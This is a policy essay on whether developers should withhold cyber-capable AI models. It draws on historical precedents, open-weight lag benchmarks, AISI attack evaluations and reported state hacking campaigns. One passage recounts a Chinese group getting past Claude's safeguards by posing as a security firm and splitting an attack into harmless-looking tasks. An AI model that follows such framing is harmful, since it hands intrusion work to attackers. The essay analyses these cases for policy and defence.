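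The encryption controls mostly hurt ordinary foreign customers of American software, such as banks and shops. They also affected some Americans, because some companies sold one weak version everywhere to avoid maintaining two. The export directive of June 2026 reached Americans too, because Anthropic responded by suspending Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. *Regulating Contested Reality*, published in Technology's Stories, describes how the Clinton administration had relaxed the encryption controls by the turn of the millennium. Jaya Baloo's view that those controls mainly delayed defenders fits this history. But encryption is a protective technology, so limits on it were bound to fall mainly on people trying to protect something.

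The export rules continued to weaken security after they ended. To comply with them, the designers of SSL and TLS, the protocols that secure web connections, had included deliberately weak "export-grade" options. Many servers still accepted these in 2015, when researchers published two attacks that exploited them. The first, FREAK, affected RSA, a common way of setting up an encrypted connection. Two months later, as Bassill wrote on his security blog at the time, Logjam did the same for another method, Diffie-Hellman.

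*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) explains how Logjam works. An attacker who controls part of the network between a browser and a server changes the browser's request so that it asks for export-grade encryption. The server answers with a 512-bit number, which is too short to be safe. The server's signature doesn't cover the grade of encryption, so the browser treats the answer as a normal one. The attacker then calculates the secret that protects the connection.

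Most of that calculation depends only on the server's number, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same one. After a week of preparation, the researchers could break a connection in about 70 seconds. In March 2015, they scanned 539,000 secure sites among the million most popular domains and found that 8.4%, or about 45,000, still accepted the weak option. The scan did not measure how many of these sites criminals attacked. Browser makers responded by refusing such short numbers. Bhargavan, one of the discoverers, later warned in a talk that obsolete cryptography can cause harm decades later.

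This part of the history doesn't carry over well to a closed AI model. Export-grade encryption survived because it was built into software on millions of machines that its designers didn't control. Anthropic controls the servers where Fable 5 passes a security question to a weaker model, so it can stop the practice the same day. But if a programmer gets a worse security review because of the filter, the flaws the review missed can stay in the product for years.

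The spread of Pretty Good Privacy is a better parallel. Like an open-weight model, the program was a good substitute that anyone could copy, so the official limit mattered much less to people willing to look for a copy.

### Wassenaar and intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among about forty countries to coordinate export controls on arms and on goods with both civil and military uses. In December 2013, its members added controls related to "intrusion software" after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

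The negotiators tried to spare security researchers. They restricted exports of the systems that create, deliver or command intrusion software, and of the "technology" needed to develop it, but not of the software itself. But in export law, technology includes know-how, so a researcher who found a flaw and explained to a foreign software maker how to exploit it might need an export licence.

The US Commerce Department proposed its own version in May 2015. It would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, and the department would by default have refused licences for products that included zero-day exploits. Google objected that it might need thousands or tens of thousands of licences, and that its engineers had to be able to share information about such products wherever they worked. After more than 250 public comments, the department dropped the draft and the US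 returned to negotiate with the other members. In December 2017, the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and the response to cyber incidents. Katie Moussouris, who signed the open letter about Fable 5 in 2026, helped negotiate the change.

The Wassenaar export controls also hindered defenders. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because it was unsure whether exploits could legally be taken across the border. Researchers at the contest show new flaws in phones so that the makers can fix them. The controls did restrict some of their intended targets. Italy, for example, withdrew the spyware company Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016. But how strictly the controls are applied depends on the government granting the licences. Israel, which follows the Wassenaar lists without being a member, continued to license exports of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware.

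In her interview with Help Net Security, Baloo recalls having to explain at the time that vulnerability research is a defensive discipline practised by millions of people. AI developers now have a similar problem of definition, because a request for a working exploit looks the same whether it comes from a criminal or a hospital's security team. Fable 5's filters were based on the subject of a request, roughly as the 2013 controls were. The access tiers Anthropic opened to security professionals in October 2026 are closer to the 2017 exemptions, because they take into account who is asking and why.

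A developer can also approve users more freely than an export office can. An official who approves a shipment seldom learns what the buyer does with it, but the developer of a closed model can watch how a customer uses the model and cut off access within minutes, so a mistaken approval does less harm. The Wassenaar experience is therefore a good argument against broad definitions, but a weaker one against vetting users at all.

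### Metasploit and other attack tools

Metasploit is a free toolkit that the security researcher H. D. Moore released in 2003. It packages exploits so that a user can choose a target and what to run on it, then launch the attack without writing code. Security teams use it to test their own systems, but some feared that novices would use it for break-ins.

Saxe groups Metasploit with fuzzing and Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with hundreds of attack tools. He says people raised the same fear about all three, and that the argument for openness won each time because it was correct. He gives no data for this. Winning a policy argument is also weak evidence about a tool's effects, since nobody can observe the same two decades without Metasploit.

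The available data are mixed. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues built a statistical model in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System* (2021) to predict which flaws attackers would use within a year. Packaged exploit code, including Metasploit's, was one of the strongest predictors. Part of that link must exist because toolkit authors and attackers both prefer flaws in popular software.

*The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2011) examined security alerts from 960 clients of an American security firm. When somebody published a flaw without first giving the software maker time to fix it, attacks began sooner and reached slightly more systems, but their total volume fell slightly. The volume may have fallen because publicity also made defenders react faster.

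Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating attacks, is a closer parallel to defender-first release because its seller, Fortra, vets buyers. Criminals still used cracked copies for years before enforcement made much difference. In 2023, Fortra joined Microsoft and a health-sector security group in a US court case to shut down the servers that ran those copies. In 2025, Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies it saw had fallen by 80% in two years.

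A closed model is easier to control than Metasploit or Cobalt Strike, which run on the user's own computer. Anyone who gets a copy of those tools can keep using it, whereas someone who steals a customer's password to an AI service has access only until the developer notices. The developer would lose this advantage if someone stole the model's files.

A cyber-capable model is also more dangerous than these tools. Metasploit mostly contains exploits for flaws that already have patches, so an organisation that keeps its software up to date faces little risk from it. A cyber-capable model can find flaws that have no patch and write a new exploit when a defender blocks the old one. Metasploit's fairly reassuring history is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a developer released such a model without safeguards.

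### Coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure also restricts security knowledge, but in a way that favours defenders, and only for a limited time. The deadline is there because software makers have a reason to be slow. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled this. A coordinator acting for the public decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the software maker decides when to release a patch. Rushing a patch is expensive. Waiting costs the customers, because attackers may find the flaw on their own, but the maker bears only a share λ of those losses:

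maker's cost = cost of patching by day *t* + λ × customers' losses

society's cost = cost of patching by day *t* + customers' losses

Suppose that patching by day *t* costs the maker *k*/*t* and that customers lose *h* a day until then. Society's total cost is lowest at *t* = √(*k*/*h*). If the maker bears only a share λ of the customers' losses, its own cost is lowest at *t* = √(*k*/(λ*h*)), so a maker that bears a quarter of the losses would take twice as long to patch as is best for society.

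Once the coordinator publishes the flaw, every attacker knows about it, and losses rise sharply if there is no patch. The maker therefore has a strong reason to finish a patch before the deadline. A deadline that is too short leaves users exposed with nothing to install, while one that is too long lets the maker work more slowly. In the model, the best policy generally lies between immediate publication and permanent secrecy.

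The CERT Coordination Center, a US body that handles vulnerability reports, has long allowed software makers 45 days before it discloses a flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, did much to establish the 90-day limit after 2014, and Landolt and colleagues mention a possible 30-day extension. Both periods are conventions that software makers can mostly meet, not results of the equations.

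There is reasonable evidence that publishing a security flaw, or threatening to, speeds up patching. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that a software maker was about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once the flaw was public. Project Zero, which gives makers a deadline before it publishes a flaw, reported that they took 52 days on average to fix the flaws it sent them in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. These figures have no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have happened without the deadline.

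Eric Rescorla raised a more basic doubt in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). Fixing a flaw prevents attacks only if an attacker would otherwise have found it before the software went out of use. But publishing the fix exposes everyone who hasn't installed it. If software contains a vast number of flaws and attackers rarely find the same ones as defenders, finding and fixing them may do more harm than good. Rescorla checked whether products were running out of flaws as people fixed them, and found no clear evidence that their quality had improved much.

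*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give security unusual attention, and found that reports of flaws present since the start of the study became less frequent over seven and a half years. These made up 62% of the 140 flaws people reported in that time. So searching can reduce the number of flaws left to find, at least when developers care enough about security and don't add new flaws too quickly.

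AI weakens Rescorla's objection but also makes coordinated disclosure harder. If many people run similar models on the same code, attackers are more likely to find the flaws that defenders have found, which makes each fix more valuable. It also means that a flaw is less likely to stay secret for 90 days. Landolt and colleagues list three conditions for coordinated disclosure to work:

- Attackers don't already know the flaw.
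- The maker can patch it before somebody else finds it.
- Turning the patch into an exploit takes long enough for users to install it.

AI puts pressure on all three, so their game is about when to release a model rather than when to disclose a flaw. They also cite a model by Canann in which disclosure helps only if zero-days are so cheap that attackers would attack anyway, and if enough users install patches. AI makes cheap zero-days more likely but does much less to get users to install patches.

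This precedent supports defender-first release more than any other, because chosen defenders get useful knowledge early and attackers have to wait. But a flaw report goes to a company that can fix that flaw, whereas a model can find flaws in almost any software, including software whose makers are not in the programme. The partners have to report those flaws to the makers, who then need time to fix them.

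Defender-first release also lacks a firm deadline. Glasswing's partners knew that other capable models would probably appear within a year, but no outside body had set a date, so they had less reason to hurry than a software maker facing a 90-day disclosure deadline. The developer might release too early because it loses sales while it waits, or too late because it doesn't bear the losses of the defenders it leaves out.

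Withholding a model from everyone resembles finding a flaw and telling nobody, which governments sometimes do on purpose. Baloo mentions the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which US agencies weigh the benefit of keeping a flaw for their own use against the harm if an adversary finds it. She wants policymakers to assess AI models in a similar way, by asking whether the total benefit to defenders outweighs the advantage to attackers.

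### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In 2026 AI developers had to decide whether to disclose mathematical weaknesses as well as software ones. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other applied to a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use, and Anthropic published both.

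HAWK is a post-quantum cryptographic scheme, which means it relies on mathematical problems that should be hard even for quantum computers. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes in public, because the world was just choosing its new standards and researchers could find the weak ones before everybody depended on them.

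Later findings did concern encryption in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography. According to the statement, the weaknesses did not affect the official US post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public.

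The government had already warned defenders. On December 2, two other bodies and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US and protects its secret networks, announced that AI companies had made such discoveries, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption.

So far, the case looks like coordinated disclosure with an unusual advantage. The replacement already exists, and defenders can switch to it without knowing what is wrong with the old method, so the warning gives attackers much less than a software patch would. The warning also led Anthropic and OpenAI to bring forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027, and Google and Mozilla to speed up theirs. But many organisations will need years to switch, and an eavesdropper can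 store encrypted messages now and read them later. Delaying publication of the attack may therefore not be enough to protect secrets that must last for decades.

The NSA reportedly went further and asked the companies to pause AI-powered cryptography research. A Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed sources who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all did so. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, found it unclear whether all three had, and the joint statement didn't announce a pause. VandeHei adds that intelligence officials feared China could steal the research and use it to break encryption.

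According to Reuters' sources, the NSA was also considering security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, and a right to see significant findings first. Such clearances would be the strictest US limit on cryptography since the 1990s, but the US has restricted scientific knowledge before. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) cites the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category of restricted information that included how to make nuclear weapons.

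*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts secrecy about dangerous findings but opposes slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She argues that people can trust an encryption method only after many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few companies. She co-founded a firm that sells encryption products, but her argument is standard among cryptographers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, partly disagreed, telling a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies do this research and who sees the results.

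Goldwasser's distinction between keeping findings secret and pausing research matters for AI models too. Secrecy can give defenders a lead if somebody warns them in time. A pause in research gives them nothing new to act on, and weaknesses that nobody has looked for stay unfixed. The main benefit of a pause is that nobody can steal work that doesn't exist. Delaying a model's training has the same benefit.

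One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause used up about two-thirds of that lead. But the 90-day estimate is for AI models in general, and Chinese researchers could be closer or further behind in code-breaking.

The findings also show that a developer has limited control over a closed model. Anthropic can withdraw a model from its customers, but they will still know about any mathematical weakness it has already helped them find. For discoveries of this kind, monitoring has to catch the dangerous request before the model answers it.

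## Can state attackers get the same capability anyway?

The critics' first premise is that strong attackers will get equivalent capability even if a developer withholds its model. The estimate that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones would support this premise if the gap were the same for security skills. In most tests of those skills, open-weight models are four to seven months behind, though a state could have better models that it keeps secret.

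A state that wants the skills of a withheld model can build its own, download an open-weight one, get past the safeguards on a model that is already on sale, or steal or copy the withheld model itself. Delaying a release doesn't stop a state from building or downloading a model, but it can make misuse and copying harder.

### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

Open-weight models put an upper limit on how long states need to catch up, because any state can download them. Many of the best are Chinese, so they also give some idea of what Chinese developers can build. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared open-weight and closed models on Epoch AI's index of security benchmarks. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list closed models with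 similar scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from March, scored 157, while GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both from April, scored 162 and 165.

In October, six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the best downloadable model still scored slightly lower than it on this index. The five-point difference is uncertain because some of the scores rest on only a few tests. By then the best closed models had reached 171.

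The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests in July on Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier on 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a website or working out what a program does without its source code. On simulated attacks on whole networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than short tasks. In 2025, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months, so the gap seems to be closing.

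Other testers also found GLM-5.2 weaker on long attacks or behind the best closed models. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that the model could handle well-defined tasks but solved none of the challenges in a set of end-to-end attacks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it probably the best open-weight model for security work at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

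The lag looks shorter on general benchmarks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each major open-weight model's lag from the first day the public could use a closed model that scored at least as well. On December 3, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

| Test | What it compares | Lag of the leading open-weight model |
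|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short security tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated attacks on whole networks | Almost 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Index of security benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Index of general benchmarks | 3 months |

Raschka's three-month estimate is a poor guide to how long a withheld model stays ahead, because his method counts only closed models that the public can use. He notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Chinese developers also have unreleased models, so the real gap between the two countries could be longer or shorter than the gap between their released models.

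The measured lag also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, puts it at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The lag may be shorter on public benchmarks because developers can tune a model for tests they have seen.

Raschka's figures also show why general ability is a weak substitute for a security test. Ergo, which anyone can download, has now reached the general score that Fable 5 had in June, and Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5. But Ergo may not match Mythos 5 in cyberattacks, because a good general score doesn't guarantee that a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. GLM-5.2, for example, was fairly close to the frontier on short tasks and much further behind on long attacks.

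A lag of the same number of months can also mean a bigger difference in capability when progress speeds up. AISI tracks the length of the security tasks that models can complete. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that its measure of capability doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. If progress is steady, the advantage of the leading model is

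ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

With a lag of six and a half months, the leader can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as the follower can if progress follows the slower rate, and 2.6 times as long if it follows the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster rate.

Forecasts of when others will match Mythos Preview point to a somewhat longer wait than the measured lags. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) repeated the company's forecast that others would reach this level within six to twelve months, or about eight to fourteen months after the April announcement. Z.ai's chief executive was a little more optimistic and told Elon Musk that his company would match the model before the first quarter of 2027, according to Udinmwen's *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns* (2026). Both companies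 had commercial reasons to expect fast progress, since Anthropic was explaining why defenders should hurry and Z.ai was promoting its models.

Open-weight models take long enough to catch up that a short delay is worthwhile against a state that depends on downloading them. The 168-day head start that did best in the two-vulnerability game would end about a month before an open-weight model typically caught up. But a year's delay would leave defenders outside the programme without the model for months after such a state had a substitute.

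### China's computing power and secret models

China has far fewer AI chips than the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in another edition of *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China. This makes it harder for Chinese developers to train models as capable as the newest American ones, and to run many large experiments while developing them.

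A shortage of computing power limits attacks much less than it limits model development, because using a model takes far less computing than creating one. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's advertised prices, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes using GLM-5.3 to write working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, starting from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. A state agency can easily afford this and can run the model on its own small cluster.

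A state may also have models that nobody else has seen. It could train an open-weight model further on its own exploits, as Saxe pointed out, or get early access to a domestic company's next model. Outsiders can't test such models, so the published lags don't show whether a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview exists. But a secret programme would draw on the same limited supply of Chinese chips.

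The software around a model can make up for some of its weaknesses. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) tested American and Chinese models and found meaningful attack skills in both. It argues that testers should assess the whole system, including the tools a model can use and how far it can act alone. Booz Allen is a US defence contractor and has an interest in making the threat look urgent, but the point is sound. An agency with experienced staff could get more out of GLM-5.3 than a benchmark measures.

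### What did Aisle's test show?

In Aisle's test, eight cheap models, some open-weight and others small commercial ones, all found the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had showcased. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Aisle's founder and chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, describes the method. Fort cut out the function that contained the flaw, explained what it was for, and asked the models to look for security problems. Each model got a single question, with no tools and no access to the rest of the code.

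The smallest model cost $0.11 per million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. A second flaw, in OpenBSD, was much harder. Only one model fully reconstructed it, and another labeled the code safe.

After readers objected that a model could get a perfect score by calling everything vulnerable, Fort also tested the repaired FreeBSD function. Most of the models reported a flaw that was no longer there. Only one was right in all three runs on both the vulnerable and repaired versions. A defender using the others would have to sort through many false alarms.

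The test provides less evidence about exploits. Fort told the models which protections FreeBSD lacked, and they described sensible ways to attack it. Mythos Preview's attack had been too large for the space available, so it split the attack across 15 requests. None of the small models proposed this, though several suggested other approaches. Fort didn't run any of them, and he says the test doesn't show that open models can find and exploit the flaw by themselves.

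*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, another LessWrong post, criticised Aisle for giving the models short extracts and hints. Fort replied that Aisle's record of finding real zero-days matched and sometimes surpassed that of Mythos Preview. But Aisle achieved that record with its whole system, which includes larger models and the firm's own expertise, so it doesn't answer the criticism of this test.

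A follow-up experiment partly answers this. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a simple program that gives a cheap model every file in turn and then asks it to check its own findings. This time nobody told the model where to look. In ten hours, it went through about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, and produced hundreds of reports. Fort's team used stronger coding assistants to examine the 30 to 40 most promising. Some described real flaws, including a memory error about 26 years old whose seriousness FreeBSD's security team had yet to judge. All of the team's experiments that weekend cost less than $100 in model fees.

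This is good evidence that finding flaws no longer requires a frontier model. Epoch AI reports a similar sign from curl, a data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. But Fort concedes that his program would miss many of the more complex flaws Aisle has found.

Aisle has a commercial interest in the results. *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity*, a page on its website, uses the test to argue that the best security products don't need the biggest models. But Fort published the models' full answers and stated most of the test's limits himself, which makes the results more credible than the marketing claim.

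The results also show a tension between the critics' first two premises, because defenders can use the same cheap models. The ability to turn flaws into a working attack remains scarce.

### Attacking a whole network

AISI tested that ability more directly on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking complete control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model has to work out how to move between computers on its own, and a mistake in an early step can block all later ones.

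Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. GLM-5.2 later followed much the same path as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck.

AISI had first tested an early version of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that when AISI tested the stronger version that Glasswing's partners had received in April, the model finished the same network in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second network, which no model had done before, in three of ten.

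AISI's test is much closer than Aisle's to what a state would want a model to do, and it shows a real difference between Mythos Preview and the open-weight models of that summer. But AISI had given the model a way into the network, nobody was trying to stop it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but it can't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

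### States using released models

A state doesn't need to build an equally capable model if it can use an existing one. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had run a spying campaign largely through Claude. According to Maschmeyer's Lawfare article *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (2026), the hackers chose about 30 targets and wrote software to direct the attack. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work, from looking for flaws to extracting data. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by telling it that it was working for a security firm and by splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless. Most of the break-in attempts failed, but a few succeeded.

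This is evidence against Saxe's doubt that serious attackers would rely on a closed model whose developer is watching. The group took that risk, and Anthropic saw its operation in detail, which it couldn't have done if the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines. Some security researchers were sceptical because Anthropic published few technical details they could check. Anthropic also has an interest in showing how capable its models are, although a report that spies misused one isn't ideal publicity.

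Chinese attackers have since combined closed and open models. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) describes 13 servers in Hong Kong that the security firm Hunt.io discovered in June. The attackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro to rework exploits and plan ways around defences. They broke into government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan and attacked companies in Taiwan. If Anthropic had blocked them, they could have continued with DeepSeek, perhaps less effectively.

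In August, Taiwan disclosed that its government agencies had been attacked in July. The Israeli AI firm Dream had discovered the attacks. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) reports that over four days, AI agents mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 user accounts and took 2,500 personnel records. The attackers had built their system from open-source agents, programs that let a model carry out a series of actions. Experts suspect Chinese hackers, but neither Dream nor Taiwan would confirm this.

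Accounts differ on how much the AI did by itself. The head of Taiwan's internet registry called the case the first known fully automated attack on a government, and TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* says eight AI models put the tool together. But Taiwan's digital ministry described a mix of ordinary hacking and AI agents. The ministry also said the agencies had successfully handled the incident, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026).

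On December 4, the New York Times reported that US officials suspected China-linked hackers of a more serious set of break-ins. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) names the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture as the affected agencies. The officials believe the hackers used ARTEX, an AI-powered attack tool. *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the tool can automate attacks on several organisations and that some of the breached networks were sensitive.

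If the officials are right, Chinese hackers have used AI against some of the best-protected targets in the world while American developers were restricting their strongest models. That gives the critics' case limited support. A tool like ARTEX organises an attack and can run on models of very different strength, so its success doesn't show that China has an equivalent of Mythos Preview. The Taiwanese case suggests a simpler explanation for some break-ins, since attackers who can crack passwords may not need a new exploit.

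The November 2025 campaign also shows that a release can help a state that has good models of its own. Hackers running Claude use American computing power, which partly makes up for China's shortage of chips. Safeguards and account checks can reduce this help without keeping the model from everyone, but a determined group got past the safeguards in place in 2025.

### Theft and copying

If a state's spies stole a model's files, the state could catch up almost immediately. It could remove the safeguards and run the model where its developer couldn't see it. The public evidence about such theft consists mostly of precautions and warnings, such as Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model, partly to protect the files better. Outsiders have used Mythos Preview without permission, but using a model through somebody's account doesn't give them its files.

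Delaying release does not protect model files already on a developer's servers from theft. If attackers stole the model during a total hold, they would have it while defenders did not, which is the worst form of the offensive overhang. Defender-first release reduces that danger, but it can also create new opportunities for theft if partners get more than online access to the model or if the developer runs it in more places.

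Copying a model's abilities is slower and less complete than stealing its files. In a technique called distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one, and the new model picks up some of the better one's abilities. In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of the Chinese developer DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. It is hard to say how much distillation has shortened the lag of Chinese models, because their developers are also good at research and publish many ideas of their own.

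Supporters of delay can point to distillation, which the catch-up figures don't account for. Open-weight developers can't train on the answers of a model they can't query, so they may need longer to match a withheld model than one on public sale. GLM-5.3's failure to match Mythos Preview by October fits this, but it hadn't quite matched GPT-5.5 either, which was publicly available. Having eight months instead of six could matter a great deal to a software maker with many flaws to fix.

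### How well does the premise hold?

In June 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that it was too late to keep these skills from attackers. Security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had just warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. But AISI and CAISI both found that GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model at the time, was well short of the frontier. Uren was right that open-weight models were catching up, but they had not yet done so. Even if attackers eventually get the same skills, a policy that aims to gain six months has not failed if they take eight months to catch up.

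Some states are also better able than others to get the same capability. China has developers a few months behind the frontier and a record of getting past safeguards, and it may secretly have better models. Iran and North Korea have no comparable AI industry, so they depend on models they can download, misuse or steal. For them, how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier is a reasonable estimate of how long catching up would take, and withholding a model may deny them some capability for half a year.

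A state that obtains the model may still struggle against difficult targets. Maschmeyer argues that AI has so far let attackers do more with fewer people but has hardly made them better at breaking into such targets and staying hidden. He reasons that attack depends on deception and defence on detection, and that language models are much better at detecting patterns than at deceiving a careful opponent. The Claude campaign fits this view, since it relied mostly on well-known tools that well-equipped defenders can recognise, and Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

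Maschmeyer's article appeared the day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and doesn't discuss it. He expected AI to become less useful as the work moves from finding flaws to writing exploits, but Mythos Preview improved most at writing exploits, which counts against that prediction. His point about deception is still open, because AISI's networks had no defenders to deceive. In *Dark models*, Kang Lee (2026) argues the opposite, that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish. The break-ins at the CIA and FBI could become important evidence for Lee's view if investigators find that AI helped the hackers stay hidden.

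AI could still matter a lot by making state attackers more efficient. An intelligence service has a limited number of skilled hackers, so it normally has to choose its targets. If AI carries out most of each attack, the service can attack thirty organisations at once and accept that most attempts will fail. Suppliers and town councils that were never worth an expert's time become worth trying, though the most valuable targets may be no worse off because the service would have attacked them anyway.

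Whether a model is released or delayed may make little difference to an elite state service that can already break into its main targets. The service can do without the model, which would add some speed and scale to its operations. The harm a delay does to defenders then counts for more in the decision, especially if the service already has an equivalent model, because the delay would deny it little more than some computing power.

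The evidence therefore supports critics of delay more strongly the longer a delay lasts. A state that relied on downloadable models would probably still have nothing as capable as a model like Mythos Preview after three months, but it probably would after a year. China could have a comparable model much sooner, and a developer deciding how long to wait can't tell from public information when that would happen.

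## Does a delay hold back criminals and unskilled attackers?

Criminals and novices can't train a frontier model or steal one from a developer's servers, so withholding it probably holds them back for longer than China when an attack needs a new exploit. Most attackers are not China, so supporters of delay can make this argument even if China will soon have equivalent models. But much ordinary crime relies on flaws that already have patches, and models on public sale in April 2026 were already good enough for many attacks of that kind.

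### How cheap attacks make small targets worthwhile

For more than a decade, a shortage of skilled hackers gave small organisations some protection. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues explain in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) that an attacker with a few experts could either concentrate on a handful of valuable targets or use generic tools to try the same attack on thousands. The hackers who stole data from the credit agency Equifax spent months on it, but a clinic with an old, custom-built booking system was hardly worth a week of an expert's time.

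AI agents weaken that protection because they can adapt an attack to each target and cost little to run again. Criminals have relied on generic methods such as ransomware partly because it took too long to work out what each victim would pay most to protect. After a break-in, an agent can work this out by reading the victim's files. Zhuo and colleagues stress that the agent doesn't have to be an expert hacker. When they wrote in February 2026, the best agents scored only 12.5% on one benchmark of attack tasks, but a criminal who tries thousands of targets can tolerate a high failure rate.

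A simple formula shows why:

profit per attempt = chance of success × (payoff − cost of collecting it) − cost of the attempt

The cost of collecting includes negotiating a ransom and laundering the money, which still require people. The numbers in the table are illustrative. Only the $50 has some basis, since it is close to AISI's cost estimate for a long attack with GLM-5.2.

| Attack on a small firm | Cost of the attempt | Chance of success | Payoff after collection costs | Profit per attempt |
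|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert working by hand | $20,000 | 20% | $3,000 | −$19,400 |
| AI agent | $50 | 2% | $3,000 | $10 |
| AI agent with a better model | $50 | 4% | $3,000 | $70 |
| AI agent after more firms install patches | $50 | 1% | $3,000 | −$20 |

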